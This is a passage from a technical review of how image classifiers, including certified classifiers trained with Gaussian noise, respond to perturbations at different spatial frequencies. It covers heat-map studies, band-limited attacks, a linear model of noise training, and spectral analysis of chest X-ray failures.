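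Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10, which changes a pixel by up to 4√2/32, or about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet they used a norm of 15.7, but a pixel changes by at most 0.10 because the perturbation is spread over a larger image. The stripes are visible at both settings, but a person can still recognise the object.

### Ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks

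Yin and colleagues used 1,000 random test images to make CIFAR-10 maps for three copies of one architecture, one with ordinary training, one with Gaussian augmentation and one with adversarial training. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at higher frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Both maps still had a patch of low error at the centre, but it was smaller than the ordinary network's.

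With 1,000 images, the standard error of a cell is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain differences this large.

The ImageNet maps covered the central 63-by-63 cells, or waves with up to 31 cycles in each direction, and used the whole validation set. Gaussian augmentation again improved robustness at higher frequencies and reduced it at low ones. This comparison did not include an adversarially trained network. Some waves of norm 24 cut accuracy below 10 per cent while leaving the picture recognisable, so an attacker could fool these networks without knowing their weights.

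The same researchers then tested whole bands of frequencies. They generated Gaussian noise for each channel, filtered it to keep only the lowest or only the highest frequencies, and rescaled it to a norm of 8. The narrowest low-frequency filter kept waves with at most one cycle in each direction. On this coarse noise, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. On high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the ordinary network.

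Results on common corruptions follow the same pattern, with some exceptions. The table shows Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over the five severity levels. Shot noise resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

| Training | Clean images | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 90% | 82% | 95% | 68% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 94% | 72% | 57% | 92% | 92% |
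| Adversarial | 87% | 73% | 77% | 87% | 83% |

Gaussian augmentation costs 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast, compared with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network also scores below the ordinary one on both, but it starts from a lower clean accuracy. Reduced contrast takes 10 points off its clean score, while it takes 14 off the ordinary network's. On these averages, its deficit on contrast therefore reflects its lower accuracy in general. Its deficit on fog is more specific, since fog takes off 15 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. (The much larger contrast deficit quoted earlier comes from a study by Ford and colleagues and concerns only the most severe level.)

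On ImageNet-C, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45 to 70 per cent, but lowered it from 57 to 47 per cent on fog and from 44 to 36 per cent on contrast.

None of these networks was smoothed or certified, and their CIFAR-10 training used weak noise, with a standard deviation that varied at random between 0 and 0.1. The base network of a certified classifier typically trains with a fixed standard deviation of 0.25 or more.

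### The certified heat map

Sun and colleagues kept the waves, the random signs and the norm of 4, but replaced the error rate in each cell with the average certified radius (ACR). They ran the full smoothing procedure on every perturbed image to compute a new certified radius. Higher values in a certified map therefore indicate greater robustness, the opposite of an ordinary map.

They tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with Gaussian augmentation, one with SmoothAdv and one with MACER. All three had high ACRs near the edges of the map, but their ACRs were below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports ACRs on clean images of 0.461, 0.519 and 0.539 respectively, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.25. A single wave of low or middle frequency therefore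 reduced the ACR by at least 35 per cent for Gaussian augmentation, 42 per cent for SmoothAdv and 44 per cent for MACER.

These waves have a norm of 4 in each channel, far larger than the certified radii for the clean images, which can't exceed 0.95 at this noise level. The smoothing noise in a channel has a standard deviation of only 0.25 along the direction of any one wave, so the added wave is 16 standard deviations long. The base network's training noise would almost never contain such a strong wave at any frequency. Although that noise was equally strong at all frequencies, the networks were robust to these waves at high frequencies but not at lower ones.

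Certified maps take an enormous amount of computation. Sun and colleagues used 200 images per cell and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. With 514 different waves, that comes to

514 × 200 × 100,000 ≈ 10 billion

runs of the base network for each classifier. An ordinary map with 1,000 images takes about 514,000 runs. At the 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, one certified map would keep a graphics card busy for about 18 days.

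Using 1,000 noisy copies would cut the work a hundredfold, but no radius could then exceed 0.62, so the map would understate the classifier's robustness at its best frequencies. Using fewer images would make each cell less precise. With 200 images and radii between 0 and 0.95, the standard error of a cell can already be as high as 0.034. This is small compared with the gap between the centre and the edges, but large enough to hide differences between neighbouring cells.

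### Whether the very lowest frequencies are weak

Noise-trained networks are less robust than an ordinary network at the very lowest frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' test with noise of at most one cycle in each direction, they made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network. They still make fewer errors at these frequencies than at slightly higher ones, as the patch of low error at the centre of their heat maps shows.

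For certified classifiers, Sun and colleagues describe the whole region around the centre of the map as weak. Another of their experiments gives a more detailed picture. They built a test set called CIFAR-10-F by adding noise centred on a chosen frequency f_c, from 1 to 16 cycles. The amplitude of the noise at frequency f is proportional to

P(f) / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α,

with up to 20 per cent of random variation. P(f) follows the clean image's own amplitude at that frequency, within fixed limits, and the phases are random. The exponent α controls how narrow the noise is. At α = 3, the denominator cuts the amplitude to 1/64 three cycles away from the centre, while at α = 0.5 it only halves it. Sun and colleagues scaled the noise to norms of 8, 10 and 12 and used four values of α, which made 192 test sets.

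When the noise was narrow (α of 2 or 3), the ACR dipped in the middle of the frequency range, so the classifiers were more robust to noise centred on the lowest frequencies than to noise centred somewhat higher. The benchmark leaves out frequency zero, which is a uniform change in brightness. Yin and colleagues found that brightening the pictures lowered the accuracy of their noise-trained and adversarially trained networks by less than 2 points each, although Sun and colleagues count brightness as a low-frequency corruption.

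Noise-trained classifiers thus seem most vulnerable to perturbations somewhat above the lowest frequencies. This may be because photographs of the same class already differ in overall brightness and in gradual changes of light across the frame, so every network learns to tolerate such changes during training. None of the studies discussed here tested this explanation on certified classifiers. The exact position of the weakest band is also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues report it as a broad region rather than cell by cell.

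### Adversarial perturbations confined to a band

A heat map uses waves that do not depend on the classifier. An attacker can instead search for the most damaging perturbation within a band of frequencies. This is a harder test because the attacker can combine all the waves in the band and choose the strength and phase of each.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran such a test on ImageNet classifiers. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. At each step of the search for a perturbation, they set its coefficients outside the permitted band to zero. They compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen bands with equal numbers of coefficients. They limited the largest change to any one pixel (the l∞ norm), with a maximum of 16/255 for attacks that aimed only to cause some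 error.

The low band was always the most effective of the four. The bands were all the same size, so its advantage came from the low frequencies and not from having fewer coefficients to search.

The low-frequency attack also beat an unrestricted attack against an adversarially trained network, succeeding in fewer steps, but it did not do so against an ordinary network. The researchers also put the filters from the four best defences in a 2017 competition in front of the adversarially trained network. These filters gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to them as undefended ones. Low-frequency perturbations computed on one network also transferred better to other, defended networks.

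Sharma and colleagues did not find this advantage on CIFAR-10, and suggested that its images are too small to have a varied spectrum. But an adversarially trained network they tested was still quite vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. An unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6 per cent of images, and an attack that used only the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients of the 1,024 in each channel succeeded on 37.0 per cent. The network misclassified 12.9 per cent of images without any attack. If the success rates include those images, as they appear to, the low-frequency attack caused 58 per cent as many additional errors as the unrestricted one while using 6 per cent of the coefficients.

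The meaning of "low" also differs between the two datasets. ImageNet pictures in this study were 299 pixels wide, and the low band that Sharma and colleagues discuss most includes waves of up to about 64 cycles per image. A CIFAR-10 picture can't hold more than 16, so by this measure the ImageNet low band covers the entire CIFAR-10 range and more.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) confined each attack to one of 64 frequencies. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and an adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low-to-middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum without changing the overall trend.

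Another of their experiments suggests a reason. During training, they deleted 90 per cent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Ordinary networks can apparently learn to classify CIFAR-10 images well without most of the coarse content, but not ImageNet images. Noise training may therefore explain more of a certified classifier's weakness on CIFAR-10 than of the same weakness on ImageNet.

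Maiya and colleagues' bands are not perfectly separate, because their attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which creates frequencies outside the intended band. They used this step to respect the l∞ limit. With the l2 norm, which doesn't require it, they reported similar patterns in the sensitivity of ordinary networks.

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency robustness is intrinsically hard to achieve or whether adversarial training seldom produces low-frequency examples. Maiya and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. When they trained networks on adversarial perturbations from a single frequency or band, the networks became robust to attacks in that band, even at low frequencies. Networks trained at middle and high frequencies withstood attacks over a fairly broad range, wider than that of networks trained at low frequencies.

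Maiya and colleagues present this result as contradicting Yin and colleagues, who found that training on random noise with the spectrum of fog made a network worse on fog. The two results are compatible, since Yin and colleagues' network did become more robust to low-frequency waves. It did worse on fog itself, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

### Why adversarial perturbations are not simply high-frequency

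Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had about the same strength at all frequencies, like white noise. People often describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, partly because they are hard to see, but these were high-frequency only relative to the photographs. Against an adversarially trained network, the same attack produced perturbations with a spectrum like that of the photographs.

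For small perturbations, a network's score is roughly linear in the pixel values. The most damaging perturbation of a given l2 norm then points along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, so it has the same spectrum as the gradient. This spectrum depends on the network because the gradient does. If a band contains a share s of the gradient's squared norm, the best perturbation within that band changes the score by √s times as much as the best unrestricted one of the same norm. An attacker who must stay in the band therefore needs 1/√s times the norm to change the score by the same amount.

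If the gradient's spectrum is flat, the 48 lowest-frequency waves of a CIFAR-10 image hold just under 5 per cent of the gradient's energy. An attacker confined to those waves would need a perturbation with a norm about 4.6 times as large as an unrestricted attacker would. A band can therefore contain effective attacks even if it is a poor choice for an unrestricted attacker.

A filter that removes high frequencies is a weak defence against adversarial perturbations. Researchers have several times proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as such a defence. Yin and colleagues pointed out that their ordinary network was not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who knows about the filter can look for errors among the frequencies it lets through.

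Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, are more optimistic about filters. They computed ordinary, unrestricted attacks and then passed the attacked images through filters that kept more and more of the spectrum. Convolutional networks, which analyse an image in small patches, scored almost the same on attacked and clean images when both contained only low frequencies. As the filter let in higher frequencies, accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so the damage to these networks came from the middle and high frequencies.

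With vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, attacked images by contrast scored 10 to 20 points below clean ones even when only low frequencies remained, and most of the damage came from low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for several attacks and three datasets. It shows which frequencies make an unrestricted attack effective. The attacker did not know about the filter, however, so the 40 per cent peak is an optimistic estimate of how well filtering would work against one who did.

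The spectrum of a network's adversarial perturbations is also an unreliable guide to how robust the network is. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied ImageNet networks whose training had pushed their internal activity towards recordings from the human visual cortex. They divided the spectrum into octaves, bands whose upper limit is twice the lower one, and measured the share of each network's perturbations that fell in each octave. They then correlated these shares with robustness across the guided networks and a set of controls:

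| Spatial frequency (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

More robust networks had perturbations with more energy at the lowest frequencies and in the 28–56 octave, but less in the 7–14 octave between them. A single scale from "low-frequency" to "high-frequency" networks can't describe this pattern. The comparison covers only about ten networks, so the exact values are uncertain.

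Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the robustness directly by scrambling the phases outside a chosen band in 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, which pushed the networks to rely on that band. Steering networks towards 28–56 cycles did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so, despite the correlation of 0.98. Steering them towards the lowest frequencies helped only modestly, although it changed their frequency reliance much more than training on the cortical recordings had. Most of the robustness must therefore have come from something else that the cortical training changed.

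A smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, built a classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. Adversarial perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

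These results limit what we can infer from the spectral bias of certified classifiers. A certified map gives direct evidence of robustness to the waves in the test, but it doesn't show that shifting the classifier's reliance to other frequencies would enlarge its certified radii.

### Where frequency tests mislead

Neural networks are not linear, so their response to several waves together is not the sum of their responses to each one. A network might withstand every wave in a heat map and still fail when two of them occur together. Real corruptions combine many waves. In some corruptions, such as reduced contrast, these waves depend on the picture, unlike the waves in a heat map.

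The tests barely vary phase, which is the position of each wave's stripes. The random sign either leaves a wave in place or shifts it by half a cycle, so only two of its possible positions are tested. The map then averages over images in which the stripes cross the object differently. A network that fails only when a dark stripe covers an animal's head would therefore appear moderately weak at that frequency. Yin and colleagues' fog experiment shows how much phase can matter, because their artificial noise matched the typical strength of fog at every frequency, but its waves were positioned differently relative to one another.

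Colour can make the test misleading in a similar way. The test's definition suggests that the sign is chosen at random for each of the three channels separately. If so, all three signs match only a quarter of the time. When they differ, the perturbation is a pattern of coloured stripes, whereas fog and changes in contrast affect all three channels in much the same way.

A wave of fixed norm is also a larger relative change to the image at high frequencies than at low ones. By Mao and Li's power law for CIFAR-10, a wave of norm 4 is about 42 times stronger at sixteen cycles than at one, relative to the image's content at each frequency. Testing with a fixed norm therefore exaggerates the fragility of ordinary networks at high frequencies and understates the weakness of certified classifiers at low frequencies, where they do worst. A test that scaled each wave to the image's strength at that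 frequency would show a greater weakness there.

Shao and colleagues added up the energy of all the waves in each octave and found that the total increased towards high frequencies for every network. Each octave contains about four times as many waves as the one below it, so even a perturbation with a flat spectrum would show a rise. Maiya and colleagues measured the strength of individual frequencies on ImageNet and found it concentrated in the low-to-middle range. The two studies measured different quantities, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

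Because certified maps use the ACR, they also can't distinguish smaller radii from wrong labels. Separate maps of accuracy and of the mean radius of correctly labelled images would show whether coarse waves mostly shrink the radii or cause wrong labels. Both maps could be computed from the same votes without running the network again, but Sun and colleagues published only the combined values.

### Finding failures on chest X-rays

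Frequency analysis can also help find images on which a classifier is likely to fail, without perturbing them. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, did this for networks that detect three common findings: collapsed lung tissue, lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, and fluid around the lungs. They trained the networks on X-rays from one collection and tested them on that collection and three others.

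For each X-ray, they averaged the amplitude over all waves of the same spatial frequency, which gives a curve of amplitude from low to high frequency. They then grouped X-rays whose curves had similar shapes, ignoring differences in overall strength, and measured the network's performance in each group. As a control, they assigned X-rays to groups at random, keeping the group sizes and the proportions of healthy and diseased patients the same.

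Performance varied more between the spectral groups than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. Networks often did much worse on X-rays with unusual spectra, which fitted into none of the larger groups, although on one collection they did better on these X-rays for two of the three findings. An unusual spectrum is therefore a reason to check a prediction but not a reliable sign that it is wrong.

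The grouping doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital could use it to flag unfamiliar X-rays before anyone has labelled them. But it can't identify the cause of an error, because X-rays with different spectra may also come from different machines or different kinds of patient. Testing whether the frequencies themselves are responsible would still require altering them and running the classifier again, as is done to make a heat map.

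## Why training on noise makes a classifier depend on coarse features

Certified classifiers probably resist fine perturbations better than coarse ones because the noise added during training hides a photograph's fine detail but barely affects its coarse structure. A network trained on these noisy images learns to classify them without the fine detail and depends more on the coarse structure, so disturbing that structure does more damage.

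A rough calculation gives the frequency above which noise is stronger than the picture on CIFAR-10. The pixel values in each colour channel of a typical picture have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If Mao and Li's power law holds at every frequency, noise with σ = 0.25 is stronger than the picture at frequencies above about five cycles per image, a range that includes more than nine tenths of all the waves. With σ = 0.5, the noise is stronger above about three cycles. A network can still recover some detail at these frequencies by combining evidence from many waves, but the detail is much less reliable than it would be without noise.

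In a shorter version of this argument, Sun and colleagues point out that Gaussian augmentation is concentrated at high frequencies relative to the original images, so training covers perturbations of fine detail well and perturbations of coarse structure poorly. Poor coverage could explain why noise training adds little robustness to fog, but not why it makes a network worse on fog than ordinary training does, as Yin and colleagues found. Noise training must also change how the network uses coarse content.

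### The effect in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes using several independent features, such as the strengths of individual waves. Within each class, feature i is normally distributed with variance v_i, and its mean is m_i in one class and −m_i in the other. For an image with feature values x_i, the log ratio of the two classes' probabilities is 2Σ m_i x_i/v_i, and the most accurate classifier picks a class by the sign of this sum. Its weight on feature i is therefore proportional to m_i/v_i, so features that differ between the classes but vary little within them get the largest weights.

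Pixel noise adds σ² to the variance of every feature, so the best weights for noisy pictures are proportional to

w_i = m_i/(v_i + σ²).

A feature keeps nearly all its weight when v_i is much larger than σ² and loses most of it when v_i is much smaller.

In an invented example, a coarse feature has m = 1 and v = 1, and a fine feature has m = 0.1 and v = 0.005. The fine feature differs less between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it separates the classes better on clean pictures.

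If we start from the average picture of one class and shift only feature i towards the other class, a shift of size t lowers the score from Σ w_j m_j by w_i t, so the label flips at t = Σ w_j m_j / w_i. Without noise in training, the coarse weight is 1, the fine weight is 20 and the starting score is 3, so the label flips after a coarse shift of 3 or a fine shift of 0.15. Training with σ = 0.25 changes the weights to 0.94 and 1.48 and the starting score to 1.09, so the required shifts become 1.16 and 0.74.

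| Training noise σ | Share of score from coarse feature | Coarse shift that flips label | Fine shift that flips label | Smallest shift in any direction | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.05 | 2.14 | 0.94 | 85% |

With σ = 0.25, the same change in the weights lets the classifier withstand a fine shift about five times as large as before and reduces the coarse shift it can withstand by more than half.

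This change also raises the certified radius of the average picture from 0.15 to 0.62. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, so this radius is exactly the size of the smallest shift in any direction that changes the classification. The radius depends on the classifier's most vulnerable direction, so it can grow even as the classifier becomes less robust to coarse shifts. Without training noise, that direction consists almost entirely of fine detail, and the classifier is more robust to coarse shifts than the radius requires.

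The same classifiers reproduce the pattern found on corrupted images. On pictures with added noise of σ = 0.25, the noise-trained classifier is right 85 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 71 per cent. If a haze instead moves every picture of one class by 1.5 along the coarse feature, towards the other class, the noise-trained classifier labels only 37 per cent of those pictures correctly and the ordinary one 81 per cent.

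The direction of the trade-off does not depend on the numbers chosen. Substituting the weights into the formula for the required shift gives

t_i = m_i + Σ_{j≠i} (m_j²/m_i) × (v_i + σ²)/(v_j + σ²).

As σ grows, every ratio of variances moves towards 1. The feature with the largest variance within a class therefore always becomes easier to attack, and the feature with the smallest variance always becomes harder to attack. Features in between can become easier or harder to attack.

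The power law suggests that the features with large variances are the coarse ones. This assumes that the variation within one class, v_i, follows the same pattern as the variation across all pictures, which the law describes. The assumption seems reasonable for classes as varied as "dog" or "lorry", but it could fail for a specialised collection in which every picture has the same layout.

Adversarial training has a related effect in a similar model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyzes two Gaussian classes and shows that, in the worst case over class means, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the line joining the means. Noise training also turns the weights toward that line, from an angle of 81 degrees to 52 at σ = 0.25 in the example above. This similarity may explain why adversarially trained networks share the weakness to fog.

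Deep networks are not linear, but parts of the account still apply to them. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) found in experiments on synthetic data that the distance to a network's decision boundary was much smaller along the feature that separated the classes than in any other direction. A network should therefore be hard to fool by perturbing a feature that it has stopped using.

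Gaussian augmentation seems to make networks stop using fine detail. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), networks trained this way made poor use of images containing only high-frequency information, although ordinary networks could use them. Their early layers had learned to act as a low-pass filter, letting coarse content through and blocking fine detail. The paper connects this result with older work on efficient coding and autoencoders, where noise also produced coarser filters, even without labels.

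### Placing a filter before the network

Yin and colleagues tested whether reliance on coarse content produces the weakness to fog without any noise training. They applied a low-pass filter during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, the filter kept waves of up to seven cycles in each direction, or 225 of the 1,024 frequencies. On ImageNet, it kept waves of up to 22 cycles, or about 4 per cent of the frequencies.

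Their high-pass filter was much milder because it removed only the mean colour and exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, which are the waves with zero cycles in at least one direction. The table shows accuracy averaged over severity levels, with Gaussian augmentation for comparison.

| Dataset and images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
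| CIFAR-10, clean | 96% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 54% |
| ImageNet, clean | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| ImageNet, fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 50% | 53% | 58% | 44% |
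| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 49% | 40% |

The low-pass filter shifted accuracy in the predicted direction in every case. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on fog and contrast about half as much as Gaussian augmentation did. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy slightly more than Gaussian augmentation did on contrast and considerably more on fog.

Relying on coarse features can account for much of a noise-trained network's weakness, but only a small part of its improvement on noise. Gaussian augmentation gained about 25 points on both shot noise on CIFAR-10 and Gaussian noise on ImageNet, while the filter gained only 7 and 4. The filter cannot remove noise at the frequencies it lets through, and the network behind it was not trained on that noise. Noise training also adjusts how the network weighs the coarse features that remain.

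On ImageNet, the high-pass filter raised accuracy by 7 points on fog and 5 on contrast but slightly lowered it on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on everything, though by only 2 points on fog compared with 14 on shot noise.

These results are harder to interpret because a filter changes the corrupted picture as well as which frequencies the network relies on. The low-pass filter removes most of the added noise before the picture reaches the network, and the high-pass filter removes part of the haze. Separating the two effects requires a method that changes which frequencies the network relies on without changing the pictures.

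### Changing the network's gradient

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) introduced Jacobian frequency regularization. This method works on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how small changes to each pixel affect the loss. For a linear classifier, this gradient is proportional to the weights w_i.

At each training step, the method takes the Fourier transform of the gradient and measures the magnitudes M_1, M_2 and so on along every row and column, from the lowest frequency to the highest. For each row or column, it then computes

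B = Π M_k^(α_k),

where the exponents α_k fall in equal steps from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. A gradient dominated by coarse patterns gives a large B. Because the exponents add up to zero, multiplying the whole gradient by a constant does not change B. The training loss includes a term that rewards a large total B, and reversing the sign of that term pushes the gradient towards high frequencies instead.

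Chan and colleagues applied both versions to CIFAR-10 networks that also had a fast form of adversarial training, which finds each perturbation in a single gradient step:

| Images | Gradient pushed to high frequencies | Adversarial training alone | Gradient pushed to low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83% | 85% | 80% |
| Fog | 67% | 63% | 57% |
| Contrast | 51% | 44% | 42% |
| Brightness | 81% | 83% | 77% |
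| Gaussian noise | 63% | 69% | 77% |

The results for fog, contrast and noise all change in the predicted direction. Repeated runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 4 points on fog and 5 to 7 on noise in the first two columns, so the comparison between the two extremes is the most reliable.

The push towards low frequencies also lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points, which could explain most of the loss on fog and all of the loss on contrast. The push towards high frequencies is better evidence, because it raised accuracy on fog and contrast while slightly lowering it on clean images. Brightness does not fit the pattern, since accuracy on it followed clean accuracy under both pushes. This agrees with the heat maps, in which the very lowest frequencies are not the weakest.

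A mild bias towards low frequencies raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on Gaussian noise from 49 to 54 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 93 per cent on clean images, hardly changed on fog and fell by less than 2 points on contrast. Chan and colleagues suggest that these networks still used both low and high frequencies, unlike adversarially trained ones, which concentrate on the lowest frequencies. Stronger biases gave worse results overall. A network may therefore be able to rely somewhat less on fine detail without depending dangerously on coarse structure.

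### Reliance on coarse features does not guarantee robustness

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether ignoring fine detail is enough to resist adversarial perturbations. They trained networks only on low-pass-filtered (blurred) pictures, then attacked them with perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel, found in 20 gradient steps.

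On CIFAR-10, the network trained on filtered images kept 92 per cent accuracy on clean images but only 0.05 per cent under attack. An adversarially trained network scored 82 per cent on clean images and 52 per cent under attack. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the networks trained on filtered images scored zero under attack. The attacks instead perturbed the coarse frequencies that these networks used. Chan and colleagues' method also had zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack unless they combined it with adversarial training.

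The linear classifier suggests why. Deleting fine features does not change the weights on the remaining features, which stay proportional to m_i/v_i. Huang, Lin and colleagues' filter kept waves of up to about eight cycles in each direction, and under Mao and Li's law, power falls about 270-fold between one cycle and eight. The classifier can therefore still place very large weights on features within that range that vary little. Filtering does not reduce those weights, whereas noise or adversarial training does.

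A nonlinear network's output can also change steeply with a coarse feature. The score sin(200πb) in the first section depends only on mean brightness b, yet a perturbation of norm 0.16 can reverse its sign. Robustness therefore depends on how quickly the output changes as well as on which spatial frequencies affect it.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports a better result for coarse content. Its experiment used STL10, whose photographs are larger than those in CIFAR-10, and replaced either the low or the high frequencies of each picture with those of another training picture chosen at random. Networks fitted the training data well from either band, but those that had to rely on low frequencies generalised better and were more robust. This is compatible with Huang, Lin and colleagues' result, because coarse content can be a better basis for robustness than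 fine content and still offer almost no protection against a strong attack.

Shao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet. Training on ordinary low-pass-filtered pictures did not make their networks more robust, whereas the phase scrambling described earlier made them modestly more robust. In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the content below 3.5 cycles reduced robustness more than scrambling only the band from 28 to 56 cycles. Coarse content thus seems to support robustness without being sufficient for it.

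Work on adversarially trained networks supports the same conclusion, since researchers have improved some by making them rely more on low frequencies and others by making them rely more on high frequencies. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) added modules that give more weight to the low frequencies of a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 47.4 to 49.3 per cent, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.1 to 82.9 per cent.

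In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) treated the same reliance on low frequencies as a defect of adversarial training. Their module recovers useful information from high-frequency features, and they too reported better robustness. If greater reliance on coarse features were itself the source of robustness, restoring fine features should have made the classifier less robust.

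### A conflicting result from weight decay

Weight decay penalises large weights during training. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, measured its effect on the small convolution filters of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The filters' high-frequency energy grew during training by 4.5 times its starting value without weight decay, but by only 1.4 times with it. The network with weight decay was more accurate on clean images (94.5 against 92.0 per cent) and scored over 6 points higher on images with reduced resolution. However, its accuracy fell faster than the other network's as Lu added Gaussian noise.

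The linear account predicts the opposite. For a linear classifier trained by least squares, weight decay and Gaussian noise are interchangeable, because each adds the same constant to every variance in the formula for the weights. Moderate weight decay should therefore help against noise, just as training on noise does.

Lu hypothesises that the network had become too specialised in clean, smooth pictures and had lost redundant features that could have helped when noise damaged the coarse ones. Alternatively, weight decay may have shifted the network's reliance towards coarse features less than the measurements suggest. Lu measured only high-frequency energy, which would also fall if weight decay shrank the filters equally at all frequencies. Networks of this type usually rescale each layer's output, which cancels such uniform shrinkage and breaks the equivalence between weight decay and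 noise training. Deleting frequency bands from the test pictures would show which frequencies the two networks used.

### Why fine detail is easier to give up

A small amount of training noise can stop a network from relying on fine detail, but it takes much more to stop it from relying on coarse structure. In the linear example, noise with σ = 0.25 reduces the weight on the fine feature to less than a thirteenth of its original value, but reduces the weight on the coarse feature by only 6 per cent. Reducing the coarse weight by the same factor as the fine weight would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in the coarse feature, 14 times as large.

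Coarse waves are also few, and each carries more information than a fine one. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter for ImageNet removed 96 per cent of all waves and lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points, while their high-pass filter removed less than 1 per cent and lowered it by 1.2 points. Similarly, Huang, Lin and colleagues' networks lost only 2.4 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after training without three quarters of the waves.

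The difference may be smaller on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, since Maiya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost little accuracy when trained without most of the coarse content.

The asymmetry could explain why training on coarse noise is not a simple way to make a classifier robust to fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on fog-like noise, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They suggest that a network can more easily learn to ignore high-frequency information because natural images are concentrated in low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) makes the same point and describes robustness to fog and contrast changes as less straightforward than robustness to noise.

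This explanation is still a conjecture. In the linear model, adding noise to the coarse feature would reduce its weight and make the classifier more robust to coarse shifts. This matches the network's better resistance to individual coarse waves, but not its losses on fog. Real fog also reduces contrast, and the next section discusses how that affects a smoothed classifier.

### From the linear model to certified classifiers

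The trade-off is proved only for linear classifiers with independent features. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental, and most of it concerns accuracy rather than certified radii. The linear formula implies that the stronger noise used to train certified classifiers should make them depend more on coarse features, but none of these studies measured how this dependence changes with σ in certified classifiers.

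Smoothing adds noise when the classifier labels a picture as well as during training, so an ordinary network can't serve as a fair baseline. Its votes on noisy copies would be poor at every frequency, and its certified radii would therefore be little evidence of which content it uses on clean pictures. One could instead hold the noise fixed, change only the base classifier's gradient using Chan and colleagues' method, and measure the certified radii on fog and on pixel noise. None of the studies discussed here did this.

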